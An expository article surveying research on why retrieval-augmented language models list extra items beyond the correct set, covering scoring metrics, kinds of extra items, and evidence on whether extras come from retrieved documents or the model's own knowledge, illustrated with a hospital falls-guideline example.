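# Why language models that answer from retrieved documents list items beyond the correct set

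## What counts as an extra item, and how it is measured

Over-inclusion is a common error of language models that answer from documents. When asked to list something the documents contain, the model returns the correct items and adds others. Suppose a hospital uses such a model to answer questions about its clinical guidelines. One guideline names five risk factors for falls in older people: a previous fall, muscle weakness, poor balance, impaired vision and sedative medication. The system prompt, an instruction the hospital places before every question, tells the model to list only the risk factors that the guideline names. When a nurse asks for these risk factors, the model lists all five but adds three extra items: anticoagulant medication, Parkinson's disease and high cholesterol.

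Precision is the share of listed items that are in the answer key, the set that annotators count as correct. For the nurse's list, it is 5/8, or 0.625. Recall is the share of the answer key that the model listed, here 5/5, or 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.77. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) uses these measures to score answers to web research questions. It also has a category, "Correct with Extraneous Answers", for responses that include every correct item and at least one more. The nurse's list fits this category, as does the paper's example of a model that gives New Hampshire and Vermont as the states bordering Maine, when only New Hampshire does.

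### How the list comes about

Answering from retrieved documents is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *RAG-TESTER* (2026), a study of how to test such systems, describes the typical steps. Software splits the documents into short passages and converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning near one another. It converts the question the same way, picks the handful of passages whose vectors are closest to the question's, and adds them to the prompt with the question. The model then writes its answer from the prompt. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a fuller version, in which a model first rewrites the question or drafts a hypothetical answer to search with. A second ranking pass then reorders the candidate passages, the best go into the prompt, and the answer includes citations.

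The search picks passages that resemble the question, whether or not they answer it. A search for risk factors for falls may well return the guideline's paragraph on injuries, which mentions anticoagulants because they make bleeding after a fall more dangerous.

Retrieved passages do not replace what the model learned in training. *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of errors in Korean financial chatbots, defines the answer as a function of the dialogue so far, the current question and the retrieved passages. It requires the answer to rest on the dialogue and the passages alone. But the model's own knowledge is part of the function rather than one of its inputs, so choosing the inputs carefully cannot remove it.

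Monea, Peyrard and colleagues (2023), in *A Glitch in the Matrix?*, call an answer factual if it is true of the world, and grounded if it is logically consistent with the information in the prompt. If a model is given an accurate text about Paris and asked where the Eiffel Tower stands, the answer "Paris" could come from the text, from memory or from both. If the text puts the tower in Rome, the grounded answer is "Rome", while the factual one is still "Paris". In the falls case, Parkinson's disease is a factual answer but not a grounded one, because it raises the risk of falling but the guideline does not mention it.

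Benchmarks now test the two properties separately. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) uses one set of questions to test what a model knows and another to test whether it keeps to a supplied document. The document test grew out of *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), where every prompt includes an instruction much like the hospital's, to answer only from the supplied text. A response fails if it contains even one informative claim that the prompt doesn't support, so including Parkinson's disease is enough to make the nurse's list fail.

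In many systems, another program reads the list, and the task is then structured extraction. The model receives a document and a schema, which is a formal description of the fields, types and list lengths that the output must have. It fills in the schema, usually as JSON, a plain-text format for data. Each test case in *ExtractBench* (2026) consists of a document, a schema and a correct JSON file from human annotators. A schema governs only the form of the output, so a list of eight risk factors is as valid as a list of five. In one domain of the benchmark, the models produced valid JSON far more often than correct JSON.

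A schema can also cause extra items. Barali and Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, gave a model an email containing a single request and a schema that required a list of at least three entries. The model returned the request, the sentence after it, and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan". In that run the minimum was only text in the prompt, so the model could have returned fewer entries. Software can instead enforce a schema through constrained decoding, which blocks every token (a word or piece of a word) that would break the schema as the model writes. The model then cannot end a list after one entry if the schema requires three.

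People make the answer key, also called the ground truth or gold set, by rules that they choose. For the falls question, one annotator lists five items; another might split sedative medication into sleeping pills and antipsychotics and list six. Barali and Paudel wrote counting rules in advance for such cases, including what to do when an email phrases one request twice. Each of them then counted the items in 40 documents without seeing the key, and their counts agreed with it on 35 and 38 of the 40. Gupta and colleagues had three reviewers research each question without seeing the proposed answer, and discarded questions that proved ambiguous.

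A person or program must then decide which listed items match which entries in the key. "Weak legs" should count as muscle weakness, for example. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026), a benchmark of questions with three to ten answers each, pairs listed items one-to-one with entries in the key, choosing the pairing with the most overlap in wording, and has a language model judge each pair. Any unpaired listed item counts as incorrect. A model that lists both "muscle weakness" and "weak legs" therefore gets one correct item and one extra. A real risk factor that the annotators missed also counts as an extra item.

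Barali and Paudel call the number of entries beyond the true count the excess. This measure can miss extra items that matching each entry against the correct set would catch. For example, if the correct set has five risk factors and a model lists four of them plus high cholesterol, the list has an extra item but no excess.

Precision across many documents can be averaged over the lists ("macro") or computed from all the items pooled together ("micro"). If one guideline produces a list of eight items, five of them right, and a second produces a list of two, both right, macro precision is 0.81 and micro precision is 0.7. Over-inclusive lists tend to be long, and pooling gives long lists more weight, so the micro figure is usually lower.

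### Three kinds of extra item

Anticoagulant medication appears in the guideline, but not as a risk factor, because blood thinners make a fall more dangerous rather than more likely. An item like this, which is in the document but does not answer the question, is a background mention. Parkinson's disease is an unsupported item that is true in the world. High cholesterol is unsupported because it does not appear in the guideline, and false because it is a risk factor for heart disease, not for falls.

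In *From Unreliable to Usable*, Qian (2026) sorts the extra items that models produced when extracting attacker groups, software vulnerabilities and attack techniques from reports on cyberattacks. For a sample of the results, language models acting as annotators checked whether the item occurs in the report, whether it belongs to the incident at hand, and whether the report connects the two as the model's output implied. An item that does not occur in the report is unsupported. An item that occurs there but belongs to another incident is a background mention; in Qian's terms, the model has taken "mentioned" for "used". If an item belongs to the incident but is missing from the answer key, the error may be in the key.

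Other classifications divide extra items differently. Cho and colleagues use "Irrelevance" for facts that are in the document but don't answer the question, such as anticoagulants, while their "Unverifiable" class covers both Parkinson's disease and high cholesterol. *FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark of machine-written summaries, separates those two. It calls an addition "benign" if world knowledge supports it, and readers may even welcome such additions, but one that is neither in the passage nor factual is unwanted. *HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) is stricter. In tasks based on a supplied text, it counts any fact the text does not entail as a hallucination, even if the fact is true. The disagreement is about what the user wants. A clinician assessing a patient might be glad of the reminder about Parkinson's disease, but it would mislead an auditor checking what the guideline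 contains. Under the system prompt in the falls case, Parkinson's disease is an error.

The F1 score does not depend on where an extra item came from or whether it is true. It simplifies to 2c/(m + n), where c is the number of correct items listed, m is the length of the model's list and n is the length of the key. For the nurse's list that is 10/13, or 0.77 again. Replacing the three extra items with three background mentions, or with three inventions, would leave the score at 0.77.

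Qian nevertheless writes that the kinds "demand different repairs". Checking that every listed item occurs in the guideline removes Parkinson's disease and high cholesterol but leaves anticoagulants. Checking the items against a medical textbook removes anticoagulants and high cholesterol but leaves Parkinson's disease. To reject anticoagulants using only the guideline, a system has to work out what role they play in the sentence that mentions them, which is harder than finding the word. A team that knows only its F1 therefore cannot tell which check to build, and it may build one that leaves most of its extra items in place.

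### Where the list ends

A language model writes one token at a time. According to *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), most models learn in training to produce a special token that marks the end of the text, and generation halts when it appears. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, prove that each step is equivalent to first deciding whether to stop and then, if the model continues, choosing which token to write. A list can be viewed the same way, since after each item the model either ends the list or starts another item.

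Suppose the model has written the guideline's five risk factors, and from then on closes the list with probability s at each opportunity. It adds no extra item with probability s, exactly one with probability (1 − s)s, exactly two with probability (1 − s)²s, and so on. The average number of extra items is the sum of each count times its probability:

0 × s + 1 × (1 − s)s + 2 × (1 − s)²s + … = (1 − s)/s

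The average is 0.25 extra items per list at s = 0.8 and 1 at s = 0.5. An average of three, the number the nurse got, would require s = 0.25. Even at s = 0.8, one list in five contains at least one extra item, so a model can stop correctly on most lists and still routinely add extra items.

This is a simplification, because the probability of stopping depends on the prompt and everything the model has written so far, so it changes from item to item. An enforced minimum of eight entries, for example, holds s at zero until the eighth is written. Real lists also mix extra items in among correct ones, and some end too early. *Not All Tokens Matter Equally* (2026) shows the risk of simply raising s. Its training method gave the end token more weight, which made models that write medical reports run on less but could also make them stop short more often. *Conditional set generation using Seq2seq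 models* (2022) instead has the model write the number of items first, so that one estimate of length guides the whole list.

The formula also does not specify what the model writes when it continues. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, examined the internal workings of two models as they listed a country's cities or an actor's films from memory. At each step, the models raised the scores of all the candidate answers and then lowered the scores of those already listed. The experiment did not test lists drawn from documents. If those work similarly, then once the model has listed the guideline's five items, the next-best candidate would have the highest score, and Parkinson's disease would be a strong candidate.

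Researchers have offered five explanations for why lists include items beyond the correct set, and more than one may apply to the same list. The extra items may come from the retrieved documents, because the model mistakes a mention of anticoagulants for an answer. They may come from the model's own knowledge, as when it has learned that Parkinson's disease causes falls and adds it without drawing on the guideline. The wording of the request may also add items, since a prompt or schema that asks for eight can lead the model to list eight. Training and scoring may reward long lists, so that a model learns to include a doubtful item rather than risk omitting a correct one. Or the answer key may be incomplete, and the "extra" item is a correct answer that the annotators left out.

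## The case that extra items come from the retrieved documents

On this view, most of the extra items are background mentions in the retrieved documents, such as the anticoagulants in the nurse's list, and the model rarely invents one. Over-inclusion would then be a normal result of giving a model a long document, because a guideline or report mentions many more drugs, diseases or people than the few that answer the question.

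If the extra items come from the retrieved documents, nearly all of them should appear somewhere in the retrieved text, and adding text that is on topic but does not answer the question should produce more of them. The first prediction has much better support than the second.

### Extra items in reports on cyberattacks

The most detailed evidence comes from Qian, who used 315 reports covering 354 attack campaigns. The answer key lists the main attacker groups, software vulnerabilities and attack techniques in each campaign. Two inexpensive models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, extracted all three kinds of item from every report, and Qian used a stronger model, GPT-6.1-Sol, for comparison. Qian fixed the prompts and scoring rules before running the evaluation.

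On the test split of 93 reports, the models found most of the correct items but also listed many others, with recall from 0.81 to 0.99 and precision from 0.06 to 0.34. GLM-5.3-Flash named an average of 15.1 vulnerabilities per report, although the answer key never has more than two. GPT-6.1-Sol did no better on vulnerabilities, with a precision of 0.057 and a recall of 0.90.

These precision figures understate how well the models did, because Qian counted every mention a model returned, while the answer key names only the main items. An earlier audit of the same corpus used a narrower matching rule and found precision of 0.67 to 0.72 on vulnerabilities.

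For each of the three models, a text search showed that at least 99.7% of the wrongly listed vulnerabilities appeared in the report. To find out what role the items played there, Qian sampled 360 of them from the output of the two cheaper models, 60 for each combination of model and kind of item. Two language models from companies whose models were not under test annotated the sample, and a third model decided 36 hard disagreements. The sample included every item the text search had not found, so such items were far more common in it than in the full output, and Qian weighted the results to correct for this.

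| What the annotators found | Share of the sample | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|
| Background mention | 37.2% | 65.6% |
| Belongs to the incident but missing from the key | 33.3% | 19.9% |
| Correct and in the key | 14.4% | 10.0% |
| No support in the report | 10.3% | 1.2% |
| In the key but judged not to belong to the incident | 3.1% | 2.7% |
| Unresolved, or wrongly connected to the incident | 1.7% | 0.6% |

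Qian presents the weighted figures as shares of the errors: 65.6% background mentions, 19.9% items that the key omits and 1.2% unsupported items. But 12.7% of the weighted total matches the key. Without those matching items, background mentions make up about 75% of the errors, items that the key omits 23% and unsupported items just over 1%. Either way, background mentions are by far the largest group and unsupported items are rare.

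The language models that did the labelling may share the weakness that Qian wanted them to detect. If so, they would have labelled some background mentions as belonging to the incident, and the true share of background mentions would be higher than 65.6%. They could also have labelled some items from the incident as background. Their agreement on whether an item belonged to the incident was 0.68 on Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect), or 0.79 without borderline cases. Qian plans to have people check some of the labels.

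Qian also asked the two cheaper models to check whether listed items were related to the incident, which bears on whether models can tell a mention from an answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered yes for 93.3% of the correct items and 92.5% of the wrong ones that appeared in the report, so its check was almost useless. GLM-5.3-Flash did better, answering yes for 87.1% of the correct items and 50.1% of those wrong ones.

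Qian also changed the output schema to request only the main items. For attacker groups, the average F1 per report rose from 0.679 to 0.789 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 0.637 to 0.803 with GLM-5.3-Flash. The models could evidently separate the main attacker from others in the background once instructed to, so some of the over-inclusion came from the original request as well as the report. The change barely helped with vulnerabilities, where F1 rose by no more than 0.015.

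### Other kinds of document

Studies of other documents mostly agree that extra items have a source in the text. *HUGO-CS* (2026) is a dataset of experiments on cold spray, a process that coats surfaces by firing metal powder at them. On 20 hand-labelled articles, many of the extra experiments that a model extracted contained real measurements from the article, which the model had failed to group or filter as instructed. In *ConstructCIE* (2026), which covers reports of construction accidents, hallucinations made up at most 3.7% of the errors of Qwen models. The other errors include excerpts that were too long or too short, so not all of them are extra items.

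*QO-Bench* (2026) tested several retrieval systems on 735 questions whose answers are lists of events. Only one system regularly listed too many. It extracts events into a database and then queries it, and its extra items were real events that were not in the answer key. The other systems more often listed too few events or returned nothing. Documents in the prompt are therefore not enough to cause over-inclusion, even if they supply most of the extra items when it occurs.

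*Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts* (2026) examined 104 apparent errors that a model made when labelling biomedical passages with the biological concepts they discuss. Of these, 17.3% were correct labels that the answer key had missed. In another 29.8%, the model had stretched a partial cue in the passage into a broader concept, and in 26.9% it had drawn an inference that the passage did not support. Only 10.6% came from a single word that triggered the wrong concept. Most of these items start from something in the document but go beyond it. For example, a model might list insomnia because a guideline notes that many patients fall at night, an error that searching the guideline for the word "insomnia" would catch.

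The view also fits small models poorly. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) classifies 2,588 wrong answers that models with 360 million to 7 billion parameters gave even though the right passage was in the prompt. The most common failure was an answer with no meaningful overlap with the passage, which accounted for all of the smallest model's failures and 61% of the largest model's. The questions called for short answers rather than lists, but the results suggest that a model must be fairly capable before the document becomes the main source of its mistakes.

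### Passages that resemble the question

In Qian's main experiment, each model received a report in segments, with no search step. In a retrieval system, the search determines which mentions reach the model, and it favors passages that look like answers.

*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question about which laboratory contained the room 404 that gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage explaining that a 404 error means the server cannot find a page is highly relevant to this question but does not name a laboratory. The guideline's paragraph on injuries is likewise relevant to its question but does not contain the answer.

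Researchers call such passages distracting. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured the effect by giving a model a question and one passage that did not contain the answer. The prompt told the model to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage held no answer. The distracting effect of the passage is the probability that the model answers anyway:

distracting effect = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | question, passage)

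A passage with a score of 0.9 leads the model to answer nine times in ten. In one example, the question is when Abraham Lincoln was born, and the passage gives the birth date of his son Robert.

Across models from 3 to 70 billion parameters, irrelevant passages that the search ranked higher were more distracting. Adding a second ranking pass made the irrelevant passages near the top even more distracting. Search software ranks an irrelevant passage near the top only if it resembles an answer, and that resemblance tends to mislead the model too. These results don't justify using worse search, because better search also finds more of the passages that contain the answer. But the irrelevant passages that remain after a good search are the ones most likely to cause errors.

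These experiments used questions with single answers. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) comes closer to lists because it tests systems that answer a question by extracting every relevant excerpt from research papers. General language models had higher recall than a model the researchers trained for the task, but much lower precision, because they took excerpts from many irrelevant passages. For a query about the number of downsampled training examples in hate speech detection, the search returned a description of a hate speech dataset that did not contain the answer. Several models correctly extracted nothing, but four others extracted text about merging labels or dataset sizes.

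### Fewer refusals when passages are present

When the passages hold no answer, the model should abstain. In *Sufficient Context*, Google researchers Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that supplying passages makes models less likely to abstain. They call the context sufficient if it has enough information for a plausible answer to the question. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to sort cases into sufficient and insufficient, after checking that it agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 test cases. In MuSiQue, a standard set of questions that require combining several facts, 55.4% of cases had insufficient context.

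Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieved passages and on 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Retrieval is meant to cause some of this decline, since many passages contain the answer. Rashtchian and Juan report stronger evidence from Google's smaller model Gemma, which gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no context and to 66.1% with insufficient context. They suggest that any added context increases the model's confidence, whether or not it helps.

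All these models are now old. *A Locally Deployed RAG-Based Academic Advising System for Course Selection* (Li and Iwata, 2026) reports a more recent test that suggests the same thing, although it involved only one model, with 7 billion parameters. Without any course information, the model declined to answer 70 of 75 questions about a university's courses. Li and Iwata then gave it passages from the syllabuses along with 25 questions that the syllabuses could not answer. It generally refused less often as they supplied more passages. They suspect that superficially related passages made it easier to produce a plausible answer.

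A separate program can check for missing evidence before the model answers, but extra passages make this check harder too. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) describes one that scores sets of passages by whether they contain enough to answer the question. Its accuracy at telling sufficient sets from insufficient ones fell from 0.847 to 0.804 when the researchers added 20 passages from other questions to both kinds of set. On one of the six datasets, it fell from 0.925 to 0.790.

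When a model writes a list, stopping is the equivalent of abstaining. If the passages contain only five risk factors, the model has to stop after the fifth, even though the passages also mention drugs and diseases that it has not listed. If passages make models less likely to refuse, they may also make models less likely to end a list. This is an inference, because the experiments above counted refusals and wrong answers rather than extra items.

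### The number of passages

Early experiments found that distracting passages lower accuracy even when the passage with the answer is also present. In *Rethinking Relevance*, Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 the passage with the answer and a growing number of distracting ones. For a question about the color of Napoleon's horse, a distracting passage might give the color of his wife's horse. Accuracy fell from 56.4% to 42.8% with one distracting passage and to 37.8% with 18. Random passages did not have this effect, and in a second experiment, adding them to passages from an ordinary search even raised accuracy. The harm therefore comes more from the passages' resemblance to the question than from the amount of text.

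Most of the loss in that experiment came with the first distracting passage. *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) found a similar pattern in much longer prompts. Each prompt, up to 128,000 tokens long, contained the passage with the answer and many added passages. The researchers varied the proportion of added passages that were "hard" distractors, which are on topic but lack the answer. The rest were random passages or filler sentences. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one set of questions, 58% of the total loss in accuracy came when hard distractors rose from none to 10% of the added passages. If accuracy had fallen evenly, that increase would have accounted for 10% of the loss.

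Their explanation rests on attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the earlier tokens as it produces the next one. The weights add up to 1, so a passage can gain weight only at the expense of others. Let p be the share of distractors that are hard. The weight on the passage with the answer is then

α(p) = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c)

Here a is the combined pull of the distractors, relative to the answer passage, if all of them are weak, b is their pull if all of them are hard, and c is the pull of the remaining text, such as the question. In a long prompt a and b are large, and the weight relative to a prompt with no hard distractors is approximately

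α(p) / α(0) ≈ 1 / (1 + p(b/a − 1))

The ratio b/a measures how much more attention a hard distractor attracts than a weak one. One of the values that Gao and colleagues plot is e⁴, or about 55. At that ratio, the answer passage keeps 1/(1 + 0.1 × 54), or 16%, of its original weight when 10% of the distractors are hard, and about 2% when all of them are. Most of the loss therefore occurs by the time 10% are hard, so removing half of the hard distractors from a prompt that has many would achieve little. Gao and colleagues found that filtering helped mainly by shortening the prompt, unless it removed nearly all of the hard distractors.

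More recent work on accuracy also finds that distracting passages do harm. In *Sieve and Sage* (2026), adding them lowered a model's accuracy on questions it could otherwise answer consistently. But in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) asked 11 models 1,500 questions with between 5 and 100 passages from ordinary search results, and for most models, accuracy generally rose with the number of passages. Some individual answers still got worse.

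The two kinds of experiment are compatible. Gao and colleagues always included the passage with the answer, so the other passages could only interfere. In a real search, the answer may be in the thirtieth passage, and a system that retrieves ten will miss it. A list question should show both effects. Retrieving more passages makes it more likely that all five risk factors reach the model, but it also brings in more drugs and diseases that are not risk factors. Recall would rise while precision fell, and the F1 score might change little.

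Qian's results are at least consistent with the claim that extra items come from the retrieved documents. In one variant, a keyword search added 3, 6 or 12 other passages from the same report to each segment the model processed. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the average F1 for attacker groups was 0.711, 0.704 and 0.703, and for vulnerabilities 0.226, 0.226 and 0.227. With GLM-5.3-Flash, going from 3 passages to 12 lowered the score for attacker groups from 0.719 to 0.683 but raised it for attack techniques from 0.344 to 0.389. This is weak evidence on whether more passages add extra items, because opposite changes in precision and recall can cancel out in F1. The added passages also came from the same report, so the model would have processed most of the names in them anyway.

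Passage quality matters far more than this. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran gave nine models the Wikipedia page from which annotators had built each list question. F1 was 34 to 65 points higher than when the models answered from memory, rising from 34.6 to 84.7 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 16.0 to 80.5 for Gemma 4 31B. The right document prevents many more errors than it causes. Some of the remaining errors could be background mentions, because the annotators built the questions from tables that also contain rows failing the question's conditions. But the F1 scores do not separate rows that a model wrongly included from rows that it missed.

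### Whether the model took the item from the text

The main objection to this view is that an item's presence in the document does not prove that the model took it from there. If the guideline's introduction mentions Parkinson's disease as a common reason for referral to a clinic, a model could still list the disease from memory alone. An annotator searching the text would find the words and record a background mention.

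Models combine retrieved documents with knowledge from training. *Evaluating LLMs for Zeolite Synthesis Event Extraction (ZSEE)* (2025) tested models on descriptions of how chemists make zeolites, a class of porous minerals. Some errors came from surface wording. For example, one model turned the word "mixed" into a "Mix" event, which was not among the 16 permitted types. Models also added steps that the text only implied, which the researchers attribute to knowledge of typical laboratory procedures. Joren and colleagues found that models correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions whose passages didn't contain enough information, and they believe that knowledge from training explains most of this. If models can supply correct items from memory while documents are in the prompt, they can also supply extra ones.

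The best reply so far is another experiment by Qian. In 45 test cases, Qian added one sentence to a report, in the report's own style, that named a fake vulnerability and said it was unrelated to the case. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still listed the vulnerability as part of the incident in 26.7% of cases, and GLM-5.3-Flash in 4.5%. The models could not have learned of the vulnerability in training because it was fake. When the added sentence instead tied a fake vulnerability to the attack, the models listed it in 95.6% and 100% of cases, respectively, but a model that is supposed to rely on the report has little reason to reject such a statement.

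The experiment shows that a model can list an item just because the text mentions it, even when the text says that the item is irrelevant. It doesn't show how many ordinary extra items arise this way. One model listed the planted item about six times as often as the other, and GPT-6.1-Sol was not tested. Ordinary background mentions also rarely come with a disclaimer, so models may list those items more often than they listed the planted one.

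The text search is a second, less direct piece of evidence against memory as the source. A model that named vulnerabilities from memory should sometimes name one that isn't in the report, but no more than 3 in 1,000 of the wrongly listed vulnerabilities were missing from it. Memory alone can hardly explain such a close match, at least for identifiers this specific. The argument is weaker for risk factors, because a guideline on falls and a model's general knowledge of falls would include many of the same ones.

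Researchers can also test models without the documents. In *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026), a study of questions that require facts from several documents, this test confirmed that the models had relied on the documents rather than on memory. *QO-Bench* gives a more mixed result for lists. Without documents, a model found only 0.6% of the correct events, so memory was almost no help in answering correctly. Yet on 9.9% of the questions, it produced a list more than twice as long as the answer key. The highest rate for any system with retrieval was 10.7%, excluding the system that over-listed genuine events. A model can therefore over-list without documents to copy from, and documents may affect which extra items appear more than whether any appear.

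It is also possible that a model mainly lists items that both appear in the retrieved text and are associated with the question from training. Parkinson's disease would then make the list because the guideline mentions it and the model already associates it with falls, and removing either source would remove the item. Neither a text search nor a fake vulnerability can detect this, so measuring how much each source contributes requires other ways of tracing where an item came from.

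## The case that extra items come from the model's own knowledge

On this view, a question about falls activates everything the model has learned about falls, and the guideline only partly overrides that knowledge. Medical texts link Parkinson's disease to falls so often that the model tends to list it whenever a prompt asks for risk factors. The guideline makes the model more likely to list the five factors it names, but it has no sentence excluding Parkinson's disease that would make that answer less likely. The model therefore lists the five and adds Parkinson's disease from memory.

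The model's own knowledge explains why lists contain items that appear nowhere in the retrieved text. An invented medical code, for instance, cannot have come from a guideline that does not contain it. The model's knowledge may also explain why it lists some background mentions and ignores others. If the introduction to a guideline on falls mentions both Parkinson's disease and kidney stones, and the model lists only Parkinson's, its knowledge of falls is the likely reason.

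If extra items come from the model's own knowledge, models should list related but wrong items even without documents. Training that weakens a model's memory, or strengthens its use of documents, should reduce unsupported answers. Experiments support both predictions, although few counted extra items in lists.

### How a model lists facts from memory

A language model is a stack of layers, each with two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes the information at the current position. Many researchers think the model stores facts in these feed-forward networks. Both parts add their output to a running total, which the model uses after the last layer to compute a score for every possible next token.

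Yan and Jia asked two models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. They translated the output of each part into token scores, which showed which words that part favored. For the request to list three cities from China, each new answer comes about roughly as follows:

1. In the middle layers, attention copies information about the subject, China, to the position where the model is about to write.
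2. From there on, the feed-forward layers raise the scores of all the answers, such as Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, including any that are already on the list.
3. From about the 28th of the 32 layers, attention lowers the scores of the cities already written, and the feed-forward layers strengthen this effect.
4. In the last layers, both parts raise the scores of the cities that remain, and the model writes the one with the highest score.

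Earlier answers make the model less likely to repeat them, but they also make it more likely to give other answers of the same kind. When Yan and Jia blocked attention to the earlier answers, the feed-forward layers gave lower scores to the answers still to come. If the same happens with items copied from a document, writing the guideline's five risk factors would make a sixth more likely.

This mechanism suppresses the subject and answers already written, but it does not include a check for whether an answer meets a further condition, such as being named in a particular guideline. Parkinson's disease would therefore remain a strong candidate after the five correct risk factors, and the main alternative would be the token that ends the list.

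That last step is an inference, because the experiment used no documents and no model had to run out of correct answers. Every prompt asked for exactly three items about a subject that had at least three. Yan and Jia also analyzed only the lists in which all three answers were right. For Llama on the song question, that was 261 of 2,077 artists. If the prompt included a guideline, attention might lower the scores of items the guideline omits, and this experiment could not have detected that.

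### When stored knowledge overrides the documents

According to a related account that covers prompts with documents, unsupported content appears when the feed-forward layers add too much stored knowledge while attention gives the documents too little weight.

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) developed this account in *ReDeEP* using Llama 2 7B, which is now an old model. They compared truthful answers with answers that contradicted or went beyond the documents, and computed two scores for each. The external context score is based on attention heads, the units that work in parallel within each layer. It measures how similar in meaning the token the model is writing is to the 10% of document tokens that a head weighs most heavily. The parametric knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward layer changes the model's prediction. Sun and colleagues take a large change to mean that the layer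 added a lot of stored knowledge.

Of the model's 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 had higher context scores on truthful answers than on unfaithful ones, while the later feed-forward layers had higher knowledge scores on the unfaithful answers. To test for cause and effect, Sun and colleagues added noise to the heads that copy text and amplified the later feed-forward layers. Both changes affected the probability the model assigned to truthful answers more than the same changes to other heads and layers did.

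They also found that the heads usually attended to the right text and that the model lost the information afterwards. If the same thing happened in the falls case, the model read the guideline's list correctly and its later layers then added Parkinson's disease. A better search or a clearer document would then not help much.

Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *InterpDetect*, repeated part of the analysis on a newer and much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6b, using questions about companies' financial reports. Unfaithful answers again had lower context scores and higher knowledge scores in the later layers. But Tan and colleagues did not find the link that Sun and colleagues had reported between context scores and the heads that copy text.

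Qwen's scores also detected errors in GPT-4.1 mini's answers about as well as in Qwen's own, with an F1 of 0.75 in both cases. This complicates the account that extra items come from the model's own knowledge, because Qwen's internal states cannot show what GPT-4.1 mini drew from memory. In this test, at least, the scores must reflect something else, probably how well the answer fits the documents.

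Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025), in *LUMINA*, object more generally that earlier work linked such scores to errors without checking that the scores measure the use of documents or of memory. They measure document use by replacing the retrieved documents with random ones and recording how much the model's next-token probabilities change. They measure memory use by how late in the stack of layers the model settles on a token. They checked that both measures behaved as expected. For example, the memory score was higher when the model had no documents. In four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, unsupported answers were again associated with low document use and high memory use.

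Strong feed-forward activity can also accompany correct output. In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) had two Llama models write long reports with citations, using up to 15 documents. They found that the feed-forward layers contributed more as the model wrote a citation number when the citation was correct than when it was false. For correct citations, the contributions of attention and the feed-forward layers also tended to point the same way in the model with 3 billion parameters, but were closer to independent in the one with 8 billion. They conclude that false citations result from poor coordination between the two parts, and that stored knowledge can help a model confirm what it reads.

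This finding concerns citation numbers, which point to documents, so it may not carry over to risk factors, though a parallel is plausible. A model that knows some medicine can more easily recognize that anticoagulants make a fall more dangerous but not more likely. The medical knowledge that leads a model to add Parkinson's disease to the list could therefore also help it leave out anticoagulants.

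### Whether a model can tell when to stop

Raising the score of an extra item doesn't add it to the answer if the model ends the list first. A model that lists from memory might stop when it runs out of items it knows, but to do so it must track how much it knows.

In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can recall the right number of items. They fine-tuned models on the diaries of 1,000 to 64,000 fictional people, each with one to eight entries, and then asked for all of one person's entries in order. An answer counted as correct only if it contained every entry without errors and nothing else. Small models recalled a seemingly random number of entries, sometimes stopping early and sometimes inventing more. Larger models with enough training data learned to recall the right number, and did no worse on long diaries than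 on short ones.

The models did much better when all of a person's entries were in one training document than when each entry had its own. Knowledge about falls is scattered across many training documents, which is the harder case. The models also came from older families and had at most about 3 billion parameters, so the experiment is weak evidence about the limits of current models.

A model that knew exactly what it knows could still list items that a guideline doesn't name. Suppose the system prompt limits the answer to the five risk factors for falls named in the guideline. If the model knows twelve and stops after listing them all, seven are extra.

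Older experiments show what happens when a model has no correct items left to write. Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, gave models the opening of a list that was supposed to have more items than exist, such as 25 colors in the Olympic rings. None of the 95 questions had more than 15 correct answers. Small models mostly repeated earlier items, while larger ones repeated less and invented more. Training models to follow instructions also generally made them repeat less and invent more.

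Ivgi and colleagues also asked models for lists about people who do not exist, such as the manga drawn by a fictitious artist. Pythia models never declined to answer. The share of invented answers was about 15% in those with fewer than a billion parameters and more than 30% in larger ones. Models still invented answers when the prompt included examples of how to abstain. The main exception was the instruction-trained version of Llama 3 70B, which more often ended the list early or changed the subject.

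These models are several generations old, and the promise of 25 items led them to continue. Still, the shift from repetition to invention makes extra items harder to detect. Simple software can remove a repeated risk factor, but identifying a plausible new one as extra requires checking it against the guideline.

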